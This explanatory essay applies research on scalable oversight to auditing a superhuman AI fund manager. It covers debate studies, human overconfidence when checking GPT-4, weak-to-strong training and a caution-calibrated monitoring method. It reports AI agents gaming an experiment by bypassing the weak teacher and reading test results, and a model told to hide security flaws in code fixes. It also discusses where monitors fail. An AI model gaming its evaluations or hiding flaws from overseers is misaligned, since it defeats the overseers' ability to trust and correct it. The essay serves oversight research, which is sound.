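The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time have a 64% chance of both succeeding. A fund might do something similar by using each year's approved manager to check the next version. Even if each check had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all had succeeded would drop below half after 14 years.

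Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better judges of debates but not better at winning them. This suggests that more capable debaters may not overwhelm a judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the debaters got stronger, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. An auditor of a superhuman manager, by contrast, would face questions too hard for them to answer.

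The percentages do not apply directly to a fund, because nobody has measured the gap between an auditor and a superhuman investor in this way, and investing has no referee who declares a winner. The researchers also told the models to act as opponents. The differences between the games are more useful than the exact rates, and they suggest giving auditors tasks in which the weaker side starts with an advantage. For example, an auditor can find an undisclosed position in the custodian's records more easily than a bad forecast in a well-written memo.

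### Research that makes people too confident

An auditor who doubts a memo might look for evidence before deciding. Recchia and colleagues tested whether this helps people judge an AI system's answers.

They were partly responding to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which reported that people who could talk to an unreliable language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. The study used a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with an AI system and researchers grade them against experts. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested that part of the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy would help an auditor very little with a manager that knows nearly everything the auditor knows.

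In the first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an AI model that was right 75% of the time. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After the discussions, the participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers. Seeing arguments for both sides did not improve their overall accuracy, though it seemed to help when the model was wrong.

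The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 participants each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right most of the time, and could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong. This also happened among participants who received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's argument.

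The same could happen with the battery sale. The auditor might confirm the contract's end date, the carmaker's share of output and the rival's lower prices, and feel more certain each time that the carmaker will leave. All three facts would be just as true if the carmaker intended to stay.

A comparison group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73% correct, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to prove that working without the AI's answers is better, but a fund could try it at little expense by giving an examiner the facts about the battery maker and the best arguments for selling and for keeping, without revealing the manager's decision. For trades that are already public, the examiner would need a disguised version of the case.

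GPT-4 is now an old model, and the participants were not auditors. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. But the researchers could detect the overconfidence only because they knew the right answers, and a fund with similarly overconfident auditors might not find out for years.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

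Researchers also study how well a strong model can learn from examples labeled by a weaker one, a method called weak-to-strong supervision. The strong model might copy the weaker model's mistakes, or it might learn the intended task and become more accurate than the weaker model.

The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher).

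If the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, the result is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve this result. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small, openly available models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

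The methods the agents had developed on chat tasks carried over only partly to new tasks. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in programming. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's usual training system. They tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this result does not rule out such gains carrying over.

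Some agents also gamed the experiment. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran code against tests and read off the results. The researchers detected these tricks and disqualified the entries.

A fund could try the same approach by having its auditor label thousands of past decisions as sound or unsound and training the AI manager on those labels. If the auditor's mistakes were random, the manager might learn to judge decisions correctly despite them. But if the auditor regularly rejected good investments in unfamiliar companies, the manager could learn to avoid those companies too.

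The fund would also struggle to tell whether a method had recovered 0.23 of the gap or 0.97. Anthropic could calculate that share because it had correct answers, both for testing and for training the strong model to its best performance. The fund would not have these answers, because nobody has a list of past investments correctly labeled as wise or unwise.

### Setting an AI system's caution

An auditor might not need to know whether every decision is right if the fund can limit how often the manager does something harmful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to set such a limit using overseers weaker than the system they supervise.

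At each decision, the AI system scores several possible actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Each overseer also scores them. The concern about an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

its own score − caution × concern.

Suppose the AI manager gives selling the battery maker a score of 0.9 and keeping it, the fallback, a score of 0.4. The overseers' concern about selling is 0.8. At a caution level of 0.5, selling gets 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the manager sells. At 0.7, selling gets 0.34, so the manager keeps the stake.

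After each decision, the method adjusts the caution level:

new caution = old caution + step size × (harm − target).

Harm is 1 if the decision was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, though values in between are possible. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful decision raises the caution level by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful decision, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful decisions at about one in 20.

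Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions, the average harm is at most

target + [(highest caution needed − starting caution) / step size + 1] / T.

The highest caution needed is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. If that level is 3 and the system starts at 0, the second term is 11/T. After 300 decisions, the guaranteed limit is 5% + 3.7% = 8.7%, and it keeps falling towards 5%. The guarantee holds however situations arise, even if an opponent chooses them.

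In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fixes for 300 software problems. The researchers told it to hide a security flaw in its most thorough fix about half the time. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with only part of the code. With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed fix 5.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% without oversight.

But the system also lost most of its advantage. It solved 14.3% of the problems under the 5% target, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% when it always chose the fallback. Strict targets might similarly leave a fund with little more than the fallback portfolio.

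The guarantee requires a fallback that never causes harm. Doing nothing doesn't qualify if the fund owns shares in a failing bank. Holding the benchmark could qualify if the fund defined harm as a large loss relative to it, though moving a large portfolio into it would have a cost. The overseers must also score every other action differently from the fallback, because no amount of caution will stop a dangerous trade that they can't distinguish from a safe one.

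Harm must also become visible fairly quickly. If harm can take up to D further decisions to appear, the guaranteed limit rises by D/T. For breaches of the mandate or wrong figures in reports, the delay might be a few days. But if the manager makes 100 large bets a year and the fund needs ten years to learn whether each was harmful, D is 1,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the guaranteed limit would then take about 202 years to fall to 10%.

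Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. An AI manager that sells insurance against a market crash might make thousands of apparently harmless decisions in a row. Each would lower the caution level slightly until it reached its minimum, leaving the manager free to sell the most insurance just before the crash.
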